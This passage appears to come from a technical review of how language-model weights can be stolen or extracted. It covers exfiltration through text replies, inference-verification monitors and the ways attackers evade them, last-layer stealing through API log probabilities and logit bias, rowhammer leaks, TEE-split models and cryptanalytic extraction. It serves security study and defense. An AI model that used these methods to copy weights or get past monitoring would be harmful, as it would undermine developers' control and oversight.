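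An appendix to the paper gives a better success criterion, though the headline figures don't use it. The attacker must keep traffic below the level that would raise an alarm, finish within a time limit and end up with a model that scores at least τ. The attacker's computing, including the retraining, must cost less than a fraction γ of what the original training cost. This condition excludes a thief who does so much retraining that the stolen weights hardly matter. Brown and colleagues leave τ and γ open, and the choice would depend on the attacker. A start-up that wants to replace Larkspur's chatbot might accept a copy that scores five points lower, while an intelligence service that wants to study the original weights might not.

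The criterion also leaves out the attacker's work on the hacked server. Compressing a large model takes computing power and storage, which the company might notice. Brown and colleagues don't include this resource use in their model, although they think an attacker could reduce the risk of detection by compressing the weights in pieces.

### Defenses that change the weights

Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress by further training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model of similar size. After this training, an attacker would need only 3 to 10 percent more bits for a copy of the same accuracy. A 10 percent increase would lengthen the 187.5-day theft to about 206 days and lower its chance of success only from 83 to 81 percent. They also considered rearranging the weights at regular intervals, so that pieces copied at different times wouldn't fit together, but found that an attacker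 could undo much of the rearrangement.

They had more success with a forensic watermark that records when and where a copy was made. Embedding 128 bits in one layer of a model took a tenth of a second on a single A100 data-center chip. After they trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message.

The watermark wouldn't make the theft less successful by either of their criteria. But if a stolen model turned up, the company could use the watermark to find out which server had leaked it and when. It's less clear whether the watermark would survive the theft they describe. The test covered further training on 1.2 million tokens, about a thousandth of what they used to restore Qwen2-1.5B. It didn't cover extreme compression or attempts to remove the mark.

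### A game that requires an exact copy

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) sets a stricter test of success. It describes the theft as a game between a company and an attacker who controls the company's server. A random string of n bits stands for the weights. The attacker sees the string and writes a reply of limited length. If the company's checking program flags the reply, the attacker loses. Otherwise, an accomplice outside the company tries to reconstruct the string from the reply, and the attacker wins only if every bit is correct.

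A checking program is called (α, ε)-exfiltration secure if it meets two conditions. It flags an honest reply with probability at most α, and no attacker can win with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of guessing the string blindly. The first condition is necessary because a program that flagged every reply would stop all theft but make the service unusable for customers.

Suppose the string has 10 bits, giving 1,024 possible strings, and the program would accept eight different replies to a particular question. Eight replies carry at most three bits, so they can distinguish at most eight strings, whatever code the attacker and the accomplice agree on. The attacker wins at most 8 times in 1,024, or 0.8 percent of the time. Blind guessing wins once in 1,024, so ε is 7/1,024. This argument depends only on how many replies the program would accept, so it also covers attacks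 nobody has thought of yet.

To keep that number low, the company records the random seed for each reply, which determines which token the server picks whenever several are possible. A separate, trusted server then repeats the calculation with the same seed and checks whether it gets the same tokens. It usually does, but computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so even an honest reply sometimes differs. The check has to tolerate these differences, and an attacker can hide stolen information only within that tolerance. A position can carry at most one bit if the check would accept two tokens there, and nothing if it would accept only one.

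Rinberg and colleagues measured this capacity with 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and four open-weight models with roughly 3 to 30 billion weights. An attacker who could choose any token in the vocabulary could send about 16 bits per token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, the program left less than 0.5 percent of that, or under 0.08 bits per token, so a 500-token reply would carry at most 40 bits. At that rate, an attacker would need about 720 billion replies to copy out Brown and colleagues' 1.8-trillion-weight model uncompressed.

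### What a 200-fold slowdown means

Cutting the capacity to 0.5 percent makes the theft at least 200 times slower. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic per day, for which the time to steal the model rises from about one day to more than 200. Those times are correct if "Gb" means gigabytes, but a lowercase b normally stands for bits. A thousand gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take 8 days without the defense and 1,600 with it, which is still 200 times slower.

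A later blog post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, gives the same example in consistent units, with a 1-terabyte model, 1 terabyte of text per day and a theft lasting one day. It estimates OpenAI's daily text from the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, but makes another arithmetic error. One trillion tokens at 2 bytes each make 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes the post gives. Correcting this raises the post's estimate to about 4 terabytes of text per day and shortens the undefended theft to six hours. A commenter estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data center per day and 1 to 10 terabytes for the weights, so one day is reasonable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Another commenter objected that if an attacker used all the traffic for the weights, every request would fail for 24 hours and customers would surely notice.

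The same objection applies to the 200-fold slowdown, which is measured against an attacker who can use the full capacity of every token. Brown and colleagues assume a more cautious attacker, who uses a tenth of the traffic, or about 4.8 bits per word. At four tokens for every three words, the limit of 0.08 bits per token is about 0.11 bits per word, so the slowdown against this attacker is roughly 45-fold. That would still be a strong defense, because the compressed text-only theft would take about 23 years instead of 187.5 days, and its chance of success would fall from 83 percent to about 0.02 percent.

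Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. In a fast theft, the attacker has all the weights before anyone can react, for example because 10,000 hacked servers each send a ten-thousandth of the file. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives the company time to find and stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, and by the time it is complete the model may no longer be worth having. Rinberg and colleagues aim to force the attacker to either go slowly or get caught. The formula of Brown and colleagues has no term for the model's declining value, so under it an undetected theft that takes two years is as successful as one that takes two days. The time limit in Brown and colleagues' appendix would correct this.

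### The assumptions behind the limit

Rinberg and colleagues assume the attacker controls both the hacked server and the questions users send, but their defense relies on several other parts of the system. The checking server has to run correctly and must not leak the weights itself. The company has to record every reply accurately, send out only replies that answer a real request, and generate random numbers the attacker can't influence. The attacker must not be able to predict which replies the company will check. The threat model excludes physical theft and side channels.

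Some of these assumptions matter a lot. If 1 percent of Larkspur's traffic went unrecorded, the attacker could use the full capacity of that traffic, which is twice as much as the checks leave in all the rest. The slowdown would fall from 200-fold to about 67-fold. An attacker who can take over the main server might well tamper with its records too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest protecting the records with cryptographic ledgers, which would reveal later changes but wouldn't by themselves catch a reply that was never recorded. Checking a random sample at least takes little work. If 1 percent of replies carry stolen data, a sample of about 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

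The amount of honest variation also depends on the system. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, the replies split at about 5 percent of the points where they could have diverged. The figure was only 0.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines. A busy commercial service may therefore give attackers more room to hide data than a laboratory test suggests. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, also found that the slowdown fell to between 60-fold and 118-fold when the attacker chose prompts that made the model's output less predictable.

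The checks must also produce alarms that a security team can use. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-positive rate as 0.01 percent in one place and as 0.01, or 1 percent, in the abstract. If a single flagged token raised an alarm, even the lower rate would produce a false alarm in about one in 20 honest 500-token replies. The researchers let each company decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm.

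Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest detector, an alarm that goes off at the first token in the most suspicious class. Over 250 replies, it went off in at least 98 percent of honest runs on each of four models, and it missed one type of attack completely. Their own method adds up evidence across whole replies and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, as long as traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration. After a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model, it detected the attack that the simple alarm missed.

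The detection method did worse against an attacker who knew the random seed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 replies. At that rate, stealing the GPT-4-like model through text alone would take about 62 years even with 32-fold compression, so the missed leak would matter little to a company worried only about theft of the full set of weights.

### Exact copies and usable copies

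Suppose an attacker gets Qwen2-1.5B out at 1.15 bits per parameter and retrains it to an MMLU score of 54.9. The attack succeeds under a criterion that accepts a two-point loss on MMLU, but fails under the exact-copy criterion, which doesn't allow even one wrong bit, because the rebuilt weights differ from the originals. Rinberg and colleagues use a random string because they treat the weights as incompressible, and no code can reliably shorten random bits. That assumption is reasonable for exact copies, but an attacker who accepts some damage can send far fewer bits.

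The game covers such a thief if n is the length of the shortest usable copy instead of the original file. The limit on bits per token still holds, but the theft takes less time. In the 1-terabyte example, the defended theft lasts 200 days. If the model can be compressed as far as Qwen2-1.5B was, to 1.15 bits per parameter, the theft takes about 14 days, and at c = 1/32 it takes about 6. Compression alone would turn a slow theft into an intermediate one, even with the defense working as intended. So a company can't tell how long the defense would delay a theft until it knows how small a usable copy of its own model can be, and published experiments have measured that only for much smaller models.

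Encryption keys are small enough to steal through a slow leak, as with side-channel attacks. At 40 bits per reply, a 256-bit key could leave in seven replies, and Rinberg and colleagues note that the thief might already have copied the encrypted weights from a backup service. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that leaks slow enough to escape their method may be too slow for stealing a whole model but can still expose small secrets. If the company sets n to the size of the weights, the checks on its main server would record almost no data leaving, even though the attacker could decrypt an exact copy.

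## Leaks of part of a model

Brown and colleagues count an attack as a failure even if the company stops it when 99 percent of the file is out. In their text-only case without compression, the attacker almost never gets the whole file out, but by the same formula would have about 17 percent of it on average when the theft ended. The danger of this attack depends on how useful 17 percent of a model is.

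### Measuring what a fragment is worth

An evaluator can most easily measure what share of the model's weights, or of the bits that encode them, has leaked. A large share isn't necessarily useful, because nobody can run a model with missing layers. The evaluator can instead fill the gaps, train the resulting model and test how well it works. The evaluator also has to train a second model in the same way without the leaked part, because only the difference between the two models' scores is due to the leak.

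A fragment can also save the attacker money. The share of the training cost saved is

1 − (cost to finish the model) / (cost to train it from scratch)

where both costs are for reaching the same quality. Finally, a fragment may make a later attack cheaper or more likely to work, even if the attacker never completes the model.

Suppose Larkspur's chatbot has 10 billion weights and answers 80 percent of a set of banking questions correctly. An intruder copies it layer by layer, and Larkspur cuts the connection after 6 billion weights. The intruder fills the missing layers with random numbers and spends $3.6 million on training, which brings the model to 78 percent. Training a model from scratch to 78 percent would have cost $4 million. The stolen layers don't help with the intruder's other goal, which is to read the confidential instructions that Larkspur's server adds to every customer's message.

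The leak contains 60 percent of the model's weights. The completed model is almost as good as Larkspur's, but mostly because of the new training. The fragment saved only 1 − 3.6/4, or 10 percent, of the training cost and did not help with the later attack. A leak of the last layer alone might contain 4 percent of the weights and save almost no training, yet make the confidential instructions much easier to recover.

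### The last layer of OpenAI's models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could calculate the last layer of some OpenAI models from the models' answers. Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a grid of weights to get a score for each token. In the largest LLaMA model, the last layer turns 8,192 numbers into 32,000 scores, so the scores can't all vary independently.

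Suppose Larkspur's model had a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. The score for "blocked" is the first hidden number, the score for "charged" is the second, and the score for "lost" is twice the second minus the first. One question might produce the scores 5, 3 and 1, and another 1, 4 and 7. Every later set of scores must be a weighted sum of these two. For example, adding them gives 6, 7 and 8. All the scores therefore lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. A customer who knows nothing about the model can find its hidden width by collecting sets of scores until every new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones, then counting the independent sets. Real scores contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues count the independent sets with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation.

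The scores also reveal the last layer, but only "up to a transformation". If Larkspur doubled both hidden numbers and halved every weight in the last layer, customers would see the same scores. The same is true of any reversible mixing of the hidden numbers that the last layer undoes. The attack therefore recovers the true grid W multiplied by an unknown square grid G with as many rows as the hidden width. For the largest LLaMA model, W has about 262 million entries and G about 67 million. An attacker who had the rest of the model would still need to work out G before attaching the recovered layer to it.

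Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer | Error in the recovered layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
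| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers measured error as the root mean square difference between the recovered weights and the true ones. In tests on public models, random weights had an error of about 0.02. To calculate the error, the researchers used the G that best matched the true weights, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The small errors therefore show that the attack found the right space of scores, not that it produced the exact weights.

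The attack recovers only a tiny share of a model's weights. It also worked on the largest LLaMA model, where the last layer makes up about 0.4 percent of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer, though they thought it might help later attacks. The model's width also gives a clue to its total size.

The attack relied on two options in the API. One reported the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers raise the score of any token, which could push it into the reported group. In their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers say they notified the vulnerable services in December 2023. Google and then OpenAI changed their APIs before the paper came out in March 2024, limiting queries that use the two options together. The attack remained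 possible but became more expensive, by a factor of about ten according to the paper. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack didn't work on its models.

### What the last layer gives away

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reports the same weakness and shows how much a small fragment of a model can help a later attack. It estimates that a customer needs about 25,000 API calls to work out one complete set of token probabilities for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. Once the customer knows the space in which the scores lie, about 800 calls are enough, because the other probabilities can be calculated from the ones already collected.

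Finlayson and colleagues estimate that finding that space would cost $512, or about $2,700 if the API gives slightly different answers to the same query, as OpenAI's did. After that, each complete set costs over 95 percent less. Complete sets are useful for training imitations and reconstructing hidden prompts, such as Larkspur's confidential instructions. The researchers consider the added danger small because both attacks were already possible without their method.

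The space also identifies the model, since two models are very unlikely to share one. If a provider's scores change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. Finlayson and colleagues think this is good for customers, who can check whether a provider is changing the model without telling them. If every disclosure counted as a successful attack, this check would count as a successful attack too.

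Their estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's size is less reliable. The data suggested a width of 4,600 to 4,650, but they guessed 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and because faulty outputs would make the width look larger. They then inferred that the model has about 7 billion active weights, as most known models of that width do. But babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, so OpenAI doesn't always choose powers of two. gpt-3.5-turbo could also have many more weights in total if it uses only some of them for each token.

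### What still works

The faster version of the attack no longer works on most commercial models. Major models no longer accept the queries it needs, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026). A slower method remains possible wherever customers can use logit bias. The customer searches for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a particular token, and that bias reveals the token's probability. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's API still allowed this in mid-2025, and that an attacker could use the results to recover hidden prompts.

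Papers differ on which companies still report probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, wrote that OpenAI was the only major provider that did, and only for a handful of models. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini alongside several OpenAI models as giving scores for the top 20 tokens. API changes between the two papers may explain the difference. The difference matters little for this attack, which needs at least as many scores per prompt as the hidden width. A customer who sees 20 scores and can't use logit bias is usually thousands of scores short.

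Recovering the last layer more exactly is much harder. Most models rescale the hidden numbers to a fixed length before the last layer, which forces the scores onto a curved surface called an ellipsoid. An attacker who can fit that surface narrows the unknown G from any reversible mixing to a rotation. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, at September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid for the largest of these models would also take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they extrapolated that time from widths of 256 or less and warn readers not to take it too literally.

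The layers below the last one are even harder to recover. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small artificial model in which one lower-layer weight matrix has 2,048 weights, and 1,792 of them (87.5 percent) could take other values without changing any output. No number of queries can recover those weights. The percentage follows from the model's design, which uses only 8 of its 64 hidden dimensions for content, so it isn't an estimate for commercial models. A thief who only wants a working model doesn't need the true values of such weights, because changing them doesn't affect the output.

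Companies could also add noise to the scores, but this protects the layer better than the width. Khilar found the exact width of the artificial model even when the noise was about as large as the scores, while the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise. Boyle and colleagues found that an attacker can cancel independent noise by sending the same prompt about 40 times and averaging the answers. They propose noise that depends on the prompt and a secret key, so repeating a prompt always gives the same noise. This defense still worked after more than 50 repetitions.

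### Stealing some of the bits from memory

An attacker who runs a program on the same machine as the model may be able to infer some bits of its weights. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) does this through rowhammer, which is electrical interference between neighboring memory cells. The attacker knows the model's architecture and has about 8 percent of its training images but can't see its answers. The attacker then uses the leaked bits to guide the training of a substitute model.

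The researchers judge the substitute by its accuracy and its fidelity, which is the share of test images on which it agrees with the original. They also use the substitute to make altered images meant to fool the original, and measure how many of these the original still classifies correctly. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights.

| What the attacker has | Substitute's accuracy | Fidelity | Original's accuracy on altered images |
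|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 72.68% | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| Architecture and 11.5% of the bits | 88.65% | 90.6% | 2.21% |
| The complete model | 93.16% | 100% | 0% |

With 11.5 percent of the bits, the attacker closed 78 percent of the gap in accuracy between the first and last rows, and 96 percent of the gap on altered images. These bits helped so much because they were the most significant bits of about 90 percent of the weights, and a weight's most significant bit shows which half of its range it is in. Adding the lower bits, which gave the attacker the full value of more than half the weights, raised accuracy only to 89.15 percent. Rakin and colleagues don't report how much training the leak saved the attacker.

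The gains were smaller in other tests. On VGG-11, a larger classifier, the most significant bits closed less than half of the gap in accuracy. On a dataset of traffic signs, which has larger images, the altered images were much less effective than those made with the complete model. The attack on ResNet-18 took 10.4 days. At the same rate, getting the most significant bits of a language model with 65 billion weights would take about 170 years. The study is good evidence that a rough fragment can be valuable, but not that this method threatens large language models.

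### Models split between protected and exposed hardware

Some developers put models on devices that their customers control. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated part of a computer's hardware meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. A model can run up to 50 times slower when all of it is inside a TEE, according to *TransLinkGuard* (2024). Many designs therefore protect only part of the model and run the rest on an ordinary graphics processor, where the owner can read it.

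These designs aim to leave a thief no better off than someone who can only send the model questions. The defense can succeed by this criterion even if the thief builds a good imitation, as long as the exposed weights didn't help. The criterion also determines how many layers must stay hidden. Suppose Larkspur installs a 40-layer model on its banks' computers, and a thief who can only ask questions can train an imitation that scores 70 percent. The imitation scores 78 percent with 30 layers exposed, 74 percent with 20, and still 70 percent with 10. Of these options, only exposing 10 layers meets the criterion, so Larkspur has to hide the other 30. A thief with more training data might get different scores, so no single number of hidden layers is safe for every model and attacker.

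Designers also disagree about which layers to hide. *TEESlice* (2024) lists systems that protect the layers nearest the output, those nearest the input, or randomly chosen ones in between. Hiding more layers may not help if a thief can read the signals that pass in and out of them. *TBNet* (2024) explains that the thief can use those signals to train replacements.

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked one block at a time inside small image models, choosing the block's inputs and reading its exact outputs. Their structural criterion is how closely the directions of the recovered weights match those of the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With 8,193 queries, they reached averages of 0.92 and 0.94 for two types of block. After they fitted the block's remaining weights, the model gave the same answer as the original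 on more than 92 percent of images, and its accuracy fell by at most 1.24 percentage points.

Everything outside that block was still the original model, so 92 percent isn't the fidelity of a model rebuilt from scratch. But a thief who can already read the exposed layers would be in much the same position. The number of queries grows with the square of the block's input width. The tested blocks had a width of 64, and the same formula gives about 34 million queries for a width of 4,096. An ordinary API doesn't offer this kind of access, so the result doesn't extend Carlini and colleagues' attack to deeper layers of commercial chatbots.

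Other designs keep the true weights in the TEE and give the graphics processor a disguised version. *Amulet* (2025) distinguishes these from designs that leave some layers unprotected for speed. The share of weights disclosed is hard to state because the device's owner can read nearly all the numbers but can't use them without undoing the disguise. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks one such scheme for language models, ArrowCloak, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in others. An evaluator who trusted the disguise would have put the leak at zero, even though the thief already had the data and lacked only a way to undo the disguise.

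### Thefts that end early

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. This fits the last layers that Carlini and colleagues recovered, which are a small part of a model and can't run without the rest. It doesn't fit DeepSteal well, because approximate values for nearly every weight gave the attacker most of ResNet-18's accuracy. The value of a fragment depends on which bits it contains, and a thief who controls the server can choose which bits to send first.

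A thief who sends a model layer by layer and loses access after 13 percent of the file is missing most of the model. The thief could instead send a rough version of every weight first and corrections afterward. Brown and colleagues' compression method suits this plan because it stores an approximation of the weights and then compresses the remaining error in further rounds. Their 2.03-bit copy of Qwen2-1.5B almost matched the original on MMLU after retraining and took up about 13 percent of the original's space. If a model the size of GPT-4 could be compressed as much with as little loss, a thief who sent the rough version first through text replies would have a 47 percent chance of getting out enough for a similar copy.

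## Recovering weights or an identical function from queries

A thief who copies bits from a server or its memory needs access to the machine. Larkspur's customers see only the replies to their questions, but the weights determine those replies, so a customer can sometimes work backward from the replies to the weights. Researchers recovered no more than the last layer of OpenAI's models, but they have recovered everything that the replies can reveal about much smaller networks.

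### Four goals for a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish four goals for an attacker in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. They study classifiers, which score each possible label and choose the highest-scoring one. In the table, O is the original model, Ô is the copy, and O(x) is the original's output for input x.

| Goal | Condition |
|---|---|
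| Exact extraction | Ô has the same architecture and the same weights as O |
| Functional equivalence | Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x |
| Fidelity | Pr[Ô and O choose the same label for x] is as high as possible, for inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution |
| Task accuracy | Pr[Ô chooses the correct label for x] is as high as possible, for inputs x drawn from the real task |

An exact copy is always functionally equivalent, and a functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on any set of inputs. Fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Suppose Larkspur also has a classifier that sorts the banks' messages and gets 90 out of 100 right. A copy that gives the same 100 answers, including the ten mistakes, has 100 percent fidelity and 90 percent accuracy. A copy that gets all 100 right has 100 percent accuracy but only 90 percent fidelity. A rival company would prefer the more accurate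 copy, while a fraudster looking for messages that Larkspur's classifier gets wrong would prefer the one that repeats its mistakes.

### Why replies can't reveal the exact weights

A neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights and adds a constant called the bias. In a ReLU network, it then replaces any negative result with zero and multiplies what is left by an outgoing weight. With an incoming weight of 3, a bias of −6 and an outgoing weight of 2, a network with one neuron computes

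f(x) = 2 × max(0, 3x − 6)

For x = 4 the output is 12, and for x = 1 it is 0. Now double the incoming weight and the bias, and halve the outgoing weight:

g(x) = 1 × max(0, 6x − 12)

The outputs are again 12 and 0, and they match for every other x too, because doubling a number before the ReLU step doubles the result. Any other positive factor would also work. An attacker who sees only outputs therefore can't tell which of infinitely many sets of weights is the real one. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the outputs either, and ten neurons have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

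Jagielski and colleagues therefore call exact extraction "purely a strawman" for such networks. The game defined by Rinberg and colleagues, which requires an exact copy, is a sensible test for an intruder on the server, but a customer could win it only by luck. An owner who suspects that another model was extracted from theirs might therefore see no resemblance when comparing the two weight files number by number.

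### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a few queries are enough to recover a logistic regression. This kind of model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. If the service reports p, the attacker can invert the logistic function to get ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each query gives one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and β), so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover them.

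Suppose Larkspur uses a logistic regression with two inputs to estimate whether a payment is fraudulent. The attacker sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets the probabilities 0.269, 0.731 and 0.119. Applying the formula to these gives −1, 1 and −2. The first value is β. The first weight is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the second is −2 − (−1) = −1. The queries have to be independent. If the third input had been (2, 0), none of the equations would have involved the second weight.

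Tramèr and colleagues used queries to copy models they had trained in their own Amazon accounts. Copying one model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. The larger attack would cost about 74 cents at Google's minimum price at the time, which was $0.50 per thousand queries. The copies matched the originals on all the inputs the researchers tested.

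"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" measures two kinds of disagreement between the extracted model and the original. Test error covers inputs like the training data, while uniform error covers inputs chosen at random from everything the model accepts, estimated from a sample of 10,000. If the models agree on all 10,000, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For logistic regression, the algebra rules out this remaining disagreement, but for more complicated models a perfect score on a sample is weaker evidence that the functions are identical.

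Hiding the probabilities didn't stop the attacks. With only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to make copies that agreed with the original on more than 99 percent of the input space. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, reports that equation-solving usually takes one to four queries per parameter. The attacker has to know the architecture, but the inputs can be meaningless.

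### Where the slope changes

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. Its output changes at a constant rate as the input changes, until a neuron switches between zero and a positive value. The rate then jumps by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

Suppose one neuron in a larger network contributes 2 × max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 6) to the output. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the expression 3x₁ + x₂ − 6 is zero, which makes this input a critical point. The output's slope rises by 2 × 3 = 6 as x₁ increases past this point, or by 2 × 1 = 2 if x₂ increases instead. The other neurons don't switch here, so their contributions cancel when the attacker subtracts the slope on one side from the slope on the other. From the jumps of 6 and 2, the attacker can infer that the incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 and set the copy's weights to 1 and 1/3. The copy's bias must then be −2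 to make the sum zero at the critical point, and with an outgoing weight of 6 it computes the same function as the original neuron.

To find critical points, the attacker moves along a straight line through the space of possible inputs and looks for changes in the output's slope. The attacker must then find out on which side of its critical point each neuron is active, which researchers call the neuron's sign. The change in slope alone doesn't show this, because a slope can rise by 6 when a neuron switches on and starts adding 6, or when it switches off and stops subtracting 6, and these are different functions.

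Jagielski and colleagues turned this idea into a working attack on networks with one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between the inputs and the scores). They assumed that the attacker sees every raw score as a 64-bit number. They used three extra queries per neuron to determine the signs and solved linear equations to recover the last layer. They copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 12,500 parameters (weights and biases) using about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original for all 10,000 test images. For a network with 100,000 parameters, the attack took about 1.2 million queries, and the labels differed on two images.

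The attack is called functionally equivalent, but these results measure fidelity on pictures of digits. A faithful copy can also be a poor model. Networks with up to 1,572,000 parameters, trained to classify small color photographs, chose the right one of ten labels only 29 to 46 percent of the time, and their copies agreed with them on more than 99 percent of the test images.

### An approximate form of functional equivalence

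Computers round numbers, so even a successful attack leaves small errors in the weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore use a criterion that tolerates some error. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S

The copy's output must be within ε of the original's on all but at most a share δ of the inputs. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, for example, the outputs must be within 0.01 of each other on at least 999 inputs out of 1,000. If both are zero, the copy is fully functionally equivalent to the original on S.

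The researchers used methods from cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, to attack networks with several hidden layers. They recovered the first layer, calculated its output, and then attacked the second layer in the same way. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third layer impossible to recover, so they refined each layer before attacking the next. The table gives their results, with each network's layer sizes listed in order from the number of inputs to the single output.

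| Layer sizes | Parameters | Queries | Largest possible output error (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

This criterion detects errors that fidelity misses. When Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov ran the older attack by Jagielski and colleagues on the 784-32-1 network, the copy's output was off by as much as 9 in a sample of a billion inputs. The largest error for their own attack was about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Yet the older attack had matched every test label on digit classifiers of about the same size. Both results are possible because a copy can choose the right label even when its scores are badly wrong, and because most random inputs look nothing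 like a handwritten digit.

The billion inputs were meant to establish ε for δ = 10⁻⁹, but the sample is a little too small. If one input in a billion had an error larger than ε, a sample of a billion would contain no such input 37 percent of the time. The errors in the table don't depend on sampling, because the researchers calculated upper bounds on them from the original and recovered weights.

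### Attacks that need less information

The 2020 attack requires that the attacker know the architecture, be able to send any numbers as inputs and receive unprocessed 64-bit outputs, and that every neuron use ReLU. In the general case, the attacker also has to try every combination of signs in a layer, with one sign per neuron. There are about a million combinations for 20 neurons and more than 10⁷⁶ for 256.

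Researchers have since relaxed most of these conditions. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), a technique called the neuron wiggle finds the signs in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each neuron. Attacks with access to raw outputs now reach at least eight layers, up from about three, in networks trained on small images.

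Other attacks use only the final label, such as "dog" or "car". The attacker looks for inputs where the label changes. In a ReLU network, the boundary between two labels consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off, so the bends reveal information about the weights. The first such attack, in 2024, took exponential time, and a polynomial-time version followed in 2025. The 2025 attack can still be slow because the attacker has to sort the collected points by neuron, and its inventors estimated that a simple approach would take weeks with a million points. They checked only afterward that the sorting would work.

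Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a more serious problem. Some neurons are almost always active, so the attacker rarely sees them switch, and finding a switch becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. One such neuron can block the whole attack, and ignoring it leaves a significant error in the copy. Ito and colleagues avoid this by recovering the missing weights from their effects on later layers.

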